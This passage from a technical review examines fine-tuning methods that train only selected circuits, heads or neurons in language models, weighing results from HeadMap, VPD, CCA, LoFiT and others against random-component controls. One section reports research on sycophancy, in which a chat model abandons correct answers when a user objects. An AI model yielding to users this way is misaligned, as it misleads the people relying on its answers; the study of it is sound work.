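The selected heads beat random ones by 1.6 points in one model and 1.0 in the other. These differences are small but consistent. Across both versions of HeadMap and both models, the selected heads did better in 31 of 32 comparisons on individual datasets. Choosing only from the heads that the search had rejected did slightly worse than choosing at random.

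In Llama 3 8B, HeadMap nearly matched LoRA even with randomly chosen heads, while training a fraction of the parameters. Most of its efficiency therefore comes from its small linear maps, and the choice of heads adds about a point. HeadMap's learning rate, five times LoRA's, may also have helped. On a separate group of language tests, where the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method, HeadMap on its own scored slightly below LoRA in both models.

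The heads also seem less specific to one task than the word "circuit" suggests. The researchers used the heads they had found for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a blank in a sentence refers to, on the other seven datasets. In Llama 2 7B, these heads kept about three quarters of the advantage over random heads, yet only 31% to 47% of them were also in the circuits for the other datasets, compared with 25% expected by chance. Perhaps a small shared group of heads accounts for most of the advantage, or perhaps the search helps mainly by avoiding heads that are useless for all the tasks.

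### Training pieces of weight matrices

All these methods work with heads, matrices or layers, which may each do several unrelated things. Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights themselves into more meaningful units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a version called VPD and applies it to a language model with 67 million parameters. It rewrites each weight matrix as

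W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a piece that detects one pattern, v, in its input and outputs one vector, u, in response. The remainder, Δ, should be small. VPD trains the pieces so that as many as possible can be switched off on any given input without changing the model's output. It also searches for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would damage that output, and trains against them.

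A model divided in this way allows a very restricted kind of fine-tuning, in which gradient descent only rescales a few existing pieces. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse them but cannot add anything new. This is an almost literal version of the idea that fine-tuning adjusts existing mechanisms.

An exploratory experiment in 2026 used this approach to make the 67-million-parameter model forget German while keeping its English. The first attempt trained the sizes of 16 pieces and also damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian, because most of the pieces responded to foreign languages in general, according to their automatically generated descriptions. One description mentioned only German.

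Training the size of that one piece worked better. The most successful runs reversed its sign and reduced the model's predictions of German text to chance, with little damage to English. They used about four German tokens, while LoRA needed 32. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but Italian still suffered because the piece also responded to Italian. LoRA restricted to the matrix containing the piece damaged all three other languages, so finding the right matrix was not enough to protect them.

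Comparing four tokens with 32 makes the method look better than it is, because the decomposition had already used German text to find and describe the piece. The experiment also removed an ability, which may be much easier than improving one. Reversing a piece that recognises German can ruin German predictions, but changing any single piece is unlikely to make a model better at arithmetic.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features*, a 2026 paper, reports that VPD's pieces become hard to interpret and poor for editing in larger models. The paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison may be biased, but the VPD researchers found problems even in the small model. When they searched longer for harmful combinations, they found sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. They also think this kind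 of adversarial test casts doubt on most circuits found by other methods, which are rarely tested this way.

### What each design costs

The designs differ most in how much work they require before the main training run:

| Design | What it trains | When it finds the circuit | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key heads only | The selected heads | Before training | A patched run for every head and example |
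| CEDF | Nearly everything, at different rates | Before training | EAP-IG on the original model |
| CircuitLoRA | LoRA in every layer, with more in five | After a full fine-tuning run | That run, and EAP-IG before and after it |
| Predicted circuit | LoRA of varying rank | After a trial run | Training on 1% of the data, then gradient estimates |
| IFCLoRA | LoRA of varying rank in attention layers | Before training | 34 minutes, for a training run of 3.5 hours |
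| HeadMap | New maps from eight heads per layer | Before training | 4 to 22 minutes per dataset |
| Rescaled pieces | One or a few numbers | Before training | Decomposing the whole model once |

Some gradient methods need far less compute than a circuit search. The method in *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) selects individual entries of the LoRA matrices in under ten seconds. Training 10,000 of these entries with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 9.5% to 64.2%, compared with 62.8% for ordinary LoRA. A circuit search should therefore be compared with these methods as well as with random selection.

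Few of these experiments test freezing directly, and the CircuitLoRA, IFCLoRA and HeadMap papers don't measure forgetting, though preventing it is the main reason to freeze anything. In the closest comparison, Chen and colleagues also used their predicted scores to train the top 20% of Mistral-7B's individual weights and freeze the rest. Varying the LoRA ranks instead scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher on all three kinds of task and about 1.4 to 2.1 points higher on a set of general tests afterwards, so letting every matrix change did not cause more forgetting. But the version with freezing trained weights directly rather than through LoRA, and Chen and colleagues suspect that LoRA itself explains much of the difference. To isolate the effect of freezing, they would have needed to apply LoRA only to the highest-scoring matrices and leave the others unchanged.

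## Can circuit fine-tuning improve multi-step reasoning?

Constructive Circuit Amplification (CCA), published by Prakash and colleagues in December 2025, tested the effect of freezing, which Chen and colleagues' comparison did not. They trained two versions of each model on the same data with the same loss, one with everything outside the circuit frozen and the other with nothing frozen. An earlier entity-tracking study, also led by Nikhil Prakash, motivated CCA.

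The researchers also tested CCA on a harder kind of task, school word problems that take several sentences to solve. The problems come from GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates with 50 versions each. For every template, they set aside 26 versions for training, 4 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test. They trained only on templates where the model scored below 80%, which left 26 templates for the strongest model and 78 for the weakest.

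The researchers used four open models already trained to follow instructions, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and two from the OLMo 2 family. They read through the models' mistakes and found that most were failures of logic, such as overlooking a fact in the question, and few were arithmetic errors.

### Finding the token where a solution goes wrong

In "42 plus 34 is equal to", the answer comes next, so researchers can look for the circuit at the last word. A written solution has no such obvious place to look, because it may run to a hundred tokens and the model makes a new prediction at each one. The model can make a mistake at any point, and the final number may only repeat an earlier error. Most circuit research avoids this problem by choosing tasks with one-token answers. For example, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained eight models to perform four tasks with smaller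 circuits, and measured every task at a single answer position.

Prakash and colleagues instead look for a pivotal token, one that decides whether the solution ends in the right answer. They first have the model solve the problem by greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring next token. Then they sample other solutions, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, to find a wrong one if the greedy solution is right, or a right one if it is wrong.

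One of their examples, from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, is a problem about 67 fourth-graders, 38 of them girls. The model calculates that 29 are boys, notes that 6 girls were absent, and adds "but". It goes on to the right answer if the next token is "the", but greedy decoding ends in a wrong one if the next token is "no". *The Weakest Link* (2026) includes another version of this problem, in which both girls and boys are absent and the question is how many boys were at school. If the wording here is similar, "no" probably begins a false statement that no boys were absent.

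The prefix method, a simpler way to find the pivotal token, takes the first token where the two solutions differ. In this example, the correct solution has a comma after "girls" and the wrong one has a full stop. But the full stop doesn't cause the error. When the researchers cut the wrong solution off just after it and let the model continue with greedy decoding, the model got the right answer.

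The branching method looks for the harmful token directly. It takes the sampled solution one token at a time (y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on) and, after each token, has the model finish the solution greedily. If f is the final answer, then in a wrong solution the token yₖ is pivotal when

f(y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) is right and f(y₁, …, yₖ) is wrong

When the greedy solution is wrong and the sampled one is right, the two conditions swap. Each training example consists of the text before the pivotal token, a desired token ("the") and an undesired one ("no").

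In the fourth-graders example, "the" is already the model's most likely next token, so training only makes it more likely. Where the greedy solution fails, training has to make a different token the most likely one. Prakash and colleagues give only the total number of examples, so it is unclear how many are of each kind.

A single greedy completion is also a crude test. A token may change the result from right to wrong while barely changing the odds of success, and the next token may change it back. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a more careful version that Microsoft had used a year earlier. Its researchers sampled many completions from each point they tested, estimated the chance of a right answer before and after a token, and kept the tokens that changed this chance sharply. They then trained Phi-4 on pairs of single tokens using DPO, without selecting any components. Its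 score on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. Many of the tokens they kept were not mistakes. In one example, both tokens began valid ways of solving an equation, but the model completed one more reliably.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to choose where to patch. It uses pairs of prompts that lead to different steps at one point in a logical argument, and patches attention heads at the token just before that step. This works when researchers know every correct step in advance, as they do with artificial logic puzzles, but ordinary word problems allow many different solutions.

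### Choosing the components and training them

CCA uses these token pairs to learn a component mask that doubles the output of each selected component. Selecting a component is worthwhile only if doubling its output widens the gap between the logits of "the" and "no" by more than λ, the penalty for selecting it. The researchers tried four values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.01, and trained each mask for up to 50 passes through the pairs.

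The mask treats a head's queries, keys and values as separate components and leaves out the output matrices. Doubling a query or key usually makes a head's attention more concentrated, while doubling a value strengthens the information the head passes on.

The researchers use the doubling only to find the components, and the final model doesn't include it. They then run 50 steps of gradient descent on the weights of the selected components, using all the pairs at every step and the same logit difference as the loss. The weights can change in any way that improves the loss, so this is ordinary circuit fine-tuning despite the word "amplification". The two logits can always move further apart, so the loss has no natural end point. The researchers therefore test the model on 400 validation problems at intervals and keep the best version.

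The masks contain between 0.13% and 1.59% of the components, though the paper's abstract presents the upper figure as the least that CCA changes. Nearly all the components counted are single neurons, so a mask can include most of a model's heads and still contain only about 1% of the components. The table compares the masks from the branching method with the published sizes of the models. The head counts are averages over several runs, and the last column is estimated from those averages.

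| Model | Components selected | Query heads selected | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17% | 337 of 672 | about 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59% | 180 of 208 | about 8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.44% | 767 of 1,600 | about 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.25% | 376 of 1,024 | about 3% |

In the smallest model, the circuit includes 87% of the query heads, so it is hard to call it a sparse mechanism for reasoning, at least in attention. The selection also varied a good deal between runs in Gemma 2 9B. The number of query heads had a standard deviation of 110, and the number of neurons averaged 649 with a standard deviation of 449.

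### Accuracy with and without the mask

Prakash and colleagues ran each version of CCA with and without the mask. Without the mask, every component can change, which amounts to full fine-tuning on the same token pairs. The table gives the original accuracy on 2,000 test problems and the gain in percentage points from each kind of training.

| Model | Original accuracy | Prefix, mask | Prefix, no mask | Branching, mask | Branching, no mask | LoRA |
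|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 4.1 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 2.9 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

With branching data, the mask makes no clear difference to accuracy. The average gain is 7.2 points with the mask and 7.5 without. Accuracy is slightly higher with the mask in two models and slightly lower in the other two. The largest difference is 1.2 points, in a model whose unmasked runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

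The choice of token matters much more than the mask. Switching from the prefix method to the branching method raises the average gain from 3.2 to 7.2 points with the mask, and from 4.8 to 7.5 without it. So the improvement comes mostly from training on well-chosen pairs of tokens, and CCA would have worked about as well without the circuit search.

The ablation by Prakash and colleagues shows that one can freeze more than 90% of a model's parameters and lose almost nothing. But it has no random-component control, so it doesn't show whether the remaining parameters have to be the ones the mask selects. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that a limited subset of components is primarily responsible for correct reasoning on these problems.

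The mask can also make fine-tuning less effective. In Gemma 2 2B with prefix data, training everything gained 9.1 points, while training only the selected components gained 2.9. One explanation is that badly chosen tokens cause the mask to select the wrong components, and freezing the rest then prevents training from compensating for the error.

We can't learn much from these gains about multi-step reasoning in general, because the training and test problems come from the same templates. If a model learns to write "the" after "6 girls were absent, but", it will probably also do better on the 20 test versions of the fourth-grader problem, which have the same structure. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on only 26 of the 100 templates. If its whole 7.4-point gain came from those templates, its accuracy on them rose by about 28 points. Prakash and colleagues don't break the scores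 down by template, and they didn't test the models on any other set of word problems.

### Does the mask protect other abilities?

The mask could still be useful if it reduced forgetting, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The researchers tested for forgetting with the humanities and STEM questions from the MMLU exam set, the factual questions in TriviaQA, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Each cell below gives the change in points after branching with the mask, branching without it, and LoRA, in that order.

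| Model | MMLU humanities | MMLU STEM | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.2 / +0.2 / +0.3 | +0.8 / +0.7 / +0.5 | +2.0 / 0.0 / +1.9 | −0.3 / −0.3 / −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0 / +0.3 / −1.0 | +0.3 / +0.6 / +0.5 | +1.3 / +1.6 / +0.5 | +0.1 / +0.7 / −2.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +0.1 / 0.0 / +0.4 | +0.1 / −0.2 / +0.2 | −0.6 / −0.5 / +1.7 | −0.3 / −0.5 / +0.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.1 / +0.4 / −0.1 | −0.1 / +0.2 / −0.3 | −0.1 / −0.6 / +0.4 | +0.1 / +2.0 / −0.2 |

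Fine-tuning caused hardly any forgetting, so there was little to prevent. Averaged over the sixteen results, scores rose by 0.2 points with the mask, 0.3 without it and 0.2 with LoRA. The largest loss was 0.6 points for both versions of CCA. LoRA lost 2.0 points on one test in the smallest model, but it also improved that model's word-problem scores the most.

The mask looks more useful with the prefix data. Gemma 2 9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA without the mask but only 0.4 with it, for practically the same gain on word problems. Gemma 2 2B also lost points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA without the mask, and lost fewer or none with it, but the masked 2B model had learned much less. So the mask may protect other abilities when the training signal is poor, but the protection is no longer visible with the better signal, which is the one anybody would use.

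These four tests may also be bad at detecting damage. At LoRA's highest learning rate, the OLMo 7B model's accuracy on the word problems fell from 73.9% to 44.2%, but its scores on both parts of MMLU and on TriviaQA rose slightly, and its TruthfulQA score fell by only 2.1 points. Answering a multiple-choice or trivia question takes only a few tokens, so a model can apparently lose much of its ability to write a correct solution while these scores barely change. A better check on CCA would include other tasks with long answers, such as writing code.

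### Is the comparison with LoRA fair?

CCA with the mask beat LoRA by 3.1 points on Gemma 2 9B and 4.8 points on OLMo 2 7B. LoRA won by 5.4 points on Gemma 2 2B and 1.1 points on OLMo 2 13B. The two methods differed in more than which weights they trained, so the choice of weights may not be the only cause of these gaps.

LoRA used standard training to reproduce whole solutions to the problems in the training set, while CCA trained on one token per example with a loss that also lowered the logit of a wrong alternative. CCA's advantage over LoRA in two models could therefore have come from the pairs, the loss, or the choice of components. The choice of components is an unlikely explanation, because the runs without a mask also beat LoRA in those two models.

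LoRA's results were also erratic. In Gemma 2 9B, it reached 85.0% at a learning rate of 0.00003 but dropped to 66.8% at 0.00005, far below the original model. In OLMo 2 7B, it made the model worse at every rate from 0.00002 upwards. Perhaps the training solutions were a poor match for the way these models already set out their answers. If so, LoRA might have done better if trained on the model's own correct solutions, and CCA's sampling already produces many of these.

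Prakash and colleagues chose not to train LoRA on the token pairs. They argue that the pairs are a core part of CCA, so sharing them would blur the comparison, and that the set is far too small for LoRA. But the set had 61% to 80% as many examples as LoRA's, and this would have been the most informative comparison for the mask. Training LoRA on the same pairs with the same loss would have shown whether finding components is necessary when a small adapter can be added to every layer. At the rank they used, LoRA would also have trained far fewer weights, equal to 0.5% to 0.8% of each model's parameters, compared with 3% to 8% for the masked updates.

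The comparison favours LoRA in one respect. For each model, the main results show the best test-set score across all the learning rates the researchers tried, so the choice of rate depended partly on the test problems.

### How much data does it need?

Prakash and colleagues recommend CCA for cases where data is scarce, and the number of examples does look small:

| Model | Token pairs, prefix | Token pairs, branching | Problems for LoRA |
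|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 510 | 512 | 676 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,283 | 1,244 | 2,028 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 864 | 845 | 1,118 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 974 | 983 | 1,222 |

CCA's lower training totals don't show that it is more data-efficient than LoRA, because both methods started from the same problems. LoRA's totals are exactly 26 versions of each selected template, and CCA's are lower because sampling didn't always produce a solution with the opposite result. CCA still needed all the problems, with their answers, to find the ones that gave a usable pair. To show that CCA is more data-efficient, the researchers would have had to train models with both methods on smaller and smaller sets and compare the scores, which they didn't do.

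CCA needs only the final answer to each problem, not a written solution, but it has to sample solutions from the model. Every problem takes a greedy solution and at least one sampled solution, and the branching method then adds a completion for each token it tests. In the fourth-grader example, "no" comes roughly 40 tokens into the solution, so finding it may take about 40 completions. If that is typical, the 512 pairs for Gemma 2 9B required about 20,000 completions. The search in the Phi-4 report tests fewer points, because it keeps splitting the solution and drops any stretch over which the chance of success barely changes, but it needs many completions at each point.

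CCA's training also takes more computation than LoRA's. Its fifty steps over all 512 pairs process 25,600 examples, while LoRA's two passes over 676 problems process 1,352. CCA must also train the mask once for each value of λ. The whole procedure is still small by the standards of model training, but it uses more computation to get more out of the same problems.

### Training on decision points without a circuit

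If most of the improvement comes from choosing which tokens to train on, a method that selects tokens and ignores components should also perform well. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) built such a method, ReasonMaxxer, in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They first compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same preceding text, the two versions preferred a different next token at only 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice was almost always among the original model's top five.

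They then let the original model write a solution and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they take as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole gain. But with greedy decoding this result was almost guaranteed, because correcting every disagreement produces the trained model's own solution.

A second experiment is more informative. Here they made the substitution only where the original model was uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its prediction:

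H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is sure of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Substituting only above a fixed cut-off affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model in one of four cases, came close in another, and clearly improved on the original model in the other two. So uncertainty is a fairly good guide to the tokens that matter, and it is much cheaper to compute than a search through completions.

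ReasonMaxxer trains on those tokens. For each of 150 problems the model writes 20 solutions, and the method keeps 50 problems on which some attempts were right and some wrong. Each attempt gets a weight:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 5 of the 20 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. At high-entropy tokens, training raises the probability of what the right attempts did and lowers the probability of what the wrong ones did. Everywhere else, it keeps the model's predictions close to the original. CCA's loss has no such restraint. The trained weights are an ordinary LoRA adapter on the attention matrices in every layer.

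ReasonMaxxer raised the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2% on 500 problems from MATH. A published model trained from the same starting point with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems scored 49.6%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, ReasonMaxxer averaged 47.2% on six benchmarks, while two models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 41.0% and 48.5%. ReasonMaxxer cost four or five dollars per model, including sampling, compared with an estimated $200 to $6,300 for the reinforcement-learning models.

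These gains are larger than CCA's, but most of the models had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to present answers properly. The benchmarks do, though, include problems that don't follow a small set of templates.

In one ablation, Akgül and colleagues trained only on the right attempts, and the score on MATH reached 39.8%, so about half of the gain came from making wrong choices less likely. CCA's loss also makes wrong choices less likely, which ordinary LoRA training doesn't do. This difference could explain why CCA beat LoRA in two models, even if targeting circuits didn't help.

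The choice of which weights to train may matter little here. Akgül and colleagues also trained small adapters to imitate the models that had gone through reinforcement learning. An adapter on only the attention output matrices scored within a few points of an adapter on all four kinds of attention matrix. CCA also improves its models, though it never trains the output matrices.

Nobody appears to have replicated CCA as of December 2026. Senthil Kumar cites it as an example of using a known circuit to restrict training, but does not test it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) identifies heads that support step-by-step solutions to word problems and proposes limiting LoRA to them, but leaves the experiment to future work. It also cautions that these heads overlap with components that do other things, so they are not a pure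 reasoning circuit.

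## What happens with truthfulness, sycophancy and language skills?

Many fine-tuning goals are less clear-cut than arithmetic, such as getting a model to stand by a correct answer, refuse dangerous requests or work better in Welsh. Researchers have also tried training only selected components for these goals, and they choose the components in three main ways.

Researchers can choose which components to train by their causal effect, measured by patching or knockouts. They can also use correlation, picking components whose activity predicts the behaviour. For example, they might train a simple classifier, called a probe, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then select the heads whose probes do best. Or they can train the model briefly as a trial and select the components that changed most.

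Correlation can mislead, because a head's activity may correlate with the user's disagreement without influencing the reply. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for steering a model's reasoning without training it, starts from the observation that many heads carry a signal of whether an answer is correct, though intervening on most of them doesn't change the answer.

### Standing by a right answer

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied one form of it by asking models questions and then objecting, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the chat version of Llama 2 13B had first answered correctly, it still admitted a mistake 99.9% of the time and switched to a wrong answer 81% of the time.

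Their method, pinpoint tuning, closely resembles the arithmetic-head method. For path patching, they replaced each head's output with its output from a conversation in which the user agrees with the answer, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Apologies" over "Yes". Disabling the top heads one after another cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. They then trained the top 64 of the model's 1,600 heads, which contain 1.3% of its parameters, on conversations in which the assistant defends right answers and corrects wrong ones. The table gives this model's results in percent, with a dash where the paper's comparison has no figure.

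| Training | Right answers kept | Accuracy before the objection | Accuracy after it | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 49.0 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.1 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 25.3 |
| LoRA | 79.7 | – | – | 37.9 |
| 64 random heads | 74.1 | 49.5 | 45.9 | – |
| 64 selected heads | 86.7 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.2 | – | – | 36.9 |

Tuning the selected heads preserved 12.7 points more of the model's right answers than tuning random heads did, averaged over five random draws. That gap is well beyond the variation between draws (a standard deviation of 4.7 points). But a model that never changed its answers would score 100% on this measure. Accuracy after the objection is a fairer measure because it also counts wrong answers that the model corrects. The selected heads lead by only 1.7 points on that measure, and random heads achieve 90% of the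 improvement.

The figures also imply that when someone objected to the model's wrong answers, it corrected about 41% of them before training, 18% after training random heads, and 13% after training the selected ones. Training the selected heads seems to have made the model less likely to change any of its answers, including the wrong ones.

Pinpoint tuning did much less damage than full fine-tuning in the Llama 2 models and in Mistral 7B. Mistral's score on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, fell from 65.8% to 8.2% after full fine-tuning but rose to 66.7% after pinpoint tuning. However, LoRA protected Llama 2 13B's maths at least as well as pinpoint tuning. In three Qwen models, full fine-tuning lowered GSM8K scores by at most 0.8 points, and pinpoint tuning by up to 1.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. But they also fully fine-tuned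 the two smaller Qwen models at a tenth of the learning rate they used for Llama, so the severe forgetting in Llama may have come from too high a rate.

The training barely affected other kinds of sycophancy. On opinion questions where users state their views first, Llama 2 13B agreed with the user 83.5% of the time before training, 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and 80.7% after full fine-tuning.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained 64 maths heads in a separate copy of the model and merged the changes from the two copies. The merged model kept 87.7% of its right answers when challenged and retained two thirds of the gain on GSM8K. This suggests that small sets of trained heads can be combined, but the researchers did not compare the result with merging fully fine-tuned models.

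### Adding a constant to a few heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, freeze all the weights and train something much smaller. In a first stage, every head gets a vector of scaling factors, A, and a penalty keeps most of the factors small. The heads with the largest vectors go through to the second stage, where the scaling factors disappear and each selected head gets a trained offset, v:

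stage 1: z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

stage 2: z ← z + v

Here z is the head's output and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The method selects heads by the size of the change in a trial run. With 32 heads selected in Llama 2 7B, the final model contains only 4,096 new numbers.

An offset is the same for every token of every input, so it can't change which tokens its head attends to. The offsets in one layer add up to one fixed vector in the residual stream. The choice of heads determines which layers receive such a vector and which directions it can point in. LoFiT is therefore a weaker test than pinpoint tuning of whether a head's own function matters.

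The main tests were TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (reasoning from an imaginary fact) and CLUTRR (working out how two people in a story are related). Each had fewer than 500 training examples. Yin and colleagues trained offsets for equal numbers of heads selected in different ways. These are averages over Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, in percent:

| Heads trained | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
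| None | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 |
| Best probes | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Largest offsets in a trial run | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 |
| Largest scaling factors in a trial run | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 |

Randomly chosen heads account for 89% of LoFiT's average improvement. LoFiT's selected heads add 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE, but almost nothing on CLUTRR. Heads selected by correlation come within two points of LoFiT's on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, and do slightly worse than random heads on CLUTRR.

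Scaling worked better than offsets in the trial runs. Picking the heads with the largest offsets did worse on TruthfulQA than picking heads at random, mainly because of a very low score in Llama 2 13B. Yin and colleagues think scaling works better because it can only amplify or suppress what a head already produces, which may make it less likely to overfit.

The selected heads seem to suit particular tasks. Using heads selected for another task lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2 13B this was worse than using random heads. The selected heads' advantage probably doesn't come only from being in good layers, because random heads drawn more often from important layers did worse than random heads drawn from the whole model.

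Yin and colleagues also compared LoRA with a larger version of LoFiT that used 10% of the heads. In Llama 2 7B, this version trained about 12,000 parameters, while LoRA trained 4.2 million. On the main tests, LoFiT's average was 1.5 points higher than LoRA's in Llama 2 7B, 0.5 points higher in Llama 2 13B and 1.2 points lower in Gemma. On a second group of tests, covering common sense, reading and maths, LoRA was ahead by 1.3 points in both Llama models.

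The LoFiT paper tested data efficiency by training Llama 2 7B on smaller and smaller sets of examples from MQuAKE and CLUTRR. LoFiT beat LoRA with up to 100 examples, and the two were about equal with 300 or more. The comparison didn't include a version with randomly chosen heads, so LoFiT's advantage on small datasets may come simply from training so few parameters.

The forgetting test also doesn't show whether the choice of heads matters. After training on TruthfulQA, the chat version of Llama 2 7B averaged 60.5% on three other question sets with LoFiT and 58.8% with LoRA, compared with 60.0% before training. Random heads might have preserved these scores just as well. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) later introduced a method that learns which heads to edit and how to edit them at the same time, so it doesn't need a separate selection stage.

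### Refusing harmful requests

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, use causal selection to make models refuse harmful requests. They run EAP-IG on each harmful request twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a helpful answer, and select the 15% or 20% of MLP neurons with the highest scores. They then train two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply. In both copies, only the vectors that the selected neurons write to the residual stream can change. The final weights are

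θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model, θ⁺ the copy trained to refuse, θ⁻ the copy trained to comply, and α the strength of the edit. The edit changes less than 5% of the model's parameters.

The controls were an edit to every neuron's output and an edit to the neurons with the lowest scores. The table gives refusal rates in percent, averaged over five categories of request, including crime and hate.

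| Neurons edited | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 1.2 | 22.6 | 0.4 |
| All | 65.0 | 8.3 | 65.9 | 5.2 |
| Lowest scores | 44.7 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 8.2 |
| Highest scores | 65.0 | 5.6 | 69.0 | 5.6 |

In Llama, editing the highest-scoring neurons raised refusals of harmful requests by 20 points more than editing the lowest-scoring ones. In Gemma the difference was under 4 points, even though the control used the neurons that should have mattered least. The Llama result may also exaggerate the difference, because Kasliwal and colleagues chose α to suit the highest-scoring neurons and reused it for the lowest-scoring ones. Editing the lowest-scoring neurons caused hardly any extra refusals of harmless requests, so a stronger edit might have been acceptable. They ran each experiment only once and did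 not test randomly selected neurons.

The edit had small effects on general knowledge and maths. Scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and fell by at most 2.5 points on GSM8K, which tests maths. The largest loss was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where one version of Llama dropped from 73.9% to 65.4%. The main results don't include these tests for the edit to all neurons, so they can't show whether restricting the edit helped preserve these abilities.

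### Neurons that respond to one language

Two studies of language skills selected neurons by correlation, used much the same measure, and reached opposite conclusions. The measure, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), starts from how often a neuron is active on text in each language:

LAPE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the neuron's activation rate on language k divided by the sum of its rates on all the languages. A neuron active only on Welsh scores zero, while one equally active on 12 languages scores log 12, or about 2.5. Low scores therefore identify language-specific neurons.

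Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained models on English examples of a reasoning task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models in other languages. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
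| Specific to the test language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Random | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

Training the neurons made no difference, whichever ones the researchers picked. However, the set-up made a benefit unlikely. Every version also trained the attention layers, and Mondal and colleagues conclude that this was enough to learn the task. The training examples were all in English, so a neuron that responds mainly to Hindi probably received very little training signal.

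In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) tried to improve performance in 12 languages, including Welsh, Georgian and Nepali. For each language, they used up to 100 million tokens of text and trained only the original weights of the neurons specific to that language, between 0.2% and 1% of the model. Their controls included full fine-tuning, LoRA and training an equal number of random neurons.

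Gurgurov and colleagues report that training the language neurons gave larger average gains on tests in the new languages than any of these controls. Llama 3.1 8B's average on general tests fell only from 63.1% to 63.0%. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to that study's choice of better-resourced languages and its use of LoRA instead of training the neurons' own weights. The language of the training text seems at least as likely an explanation.

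The random control may also have been too easy to beat. The language neurons cluster in the upper layers, while the random ones were spread evenly through the model. Each language neuron also had to be among the most active 5% on text in its language. Random neurons are usually much less active, so they receive smaller updates from the same text. Matching the random neurons by layer and activity would show whether being specific to a language matters.

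### Invented objects in image captions

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, tried to reduce this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images and text. They first shortlisted attention heads that attend less to the image when the model names an invented object. To measure causal effects, they then disabled heads one at a time, including some outside this shortlist, and kept the 32 whose removal most changed the probability of invented objects.

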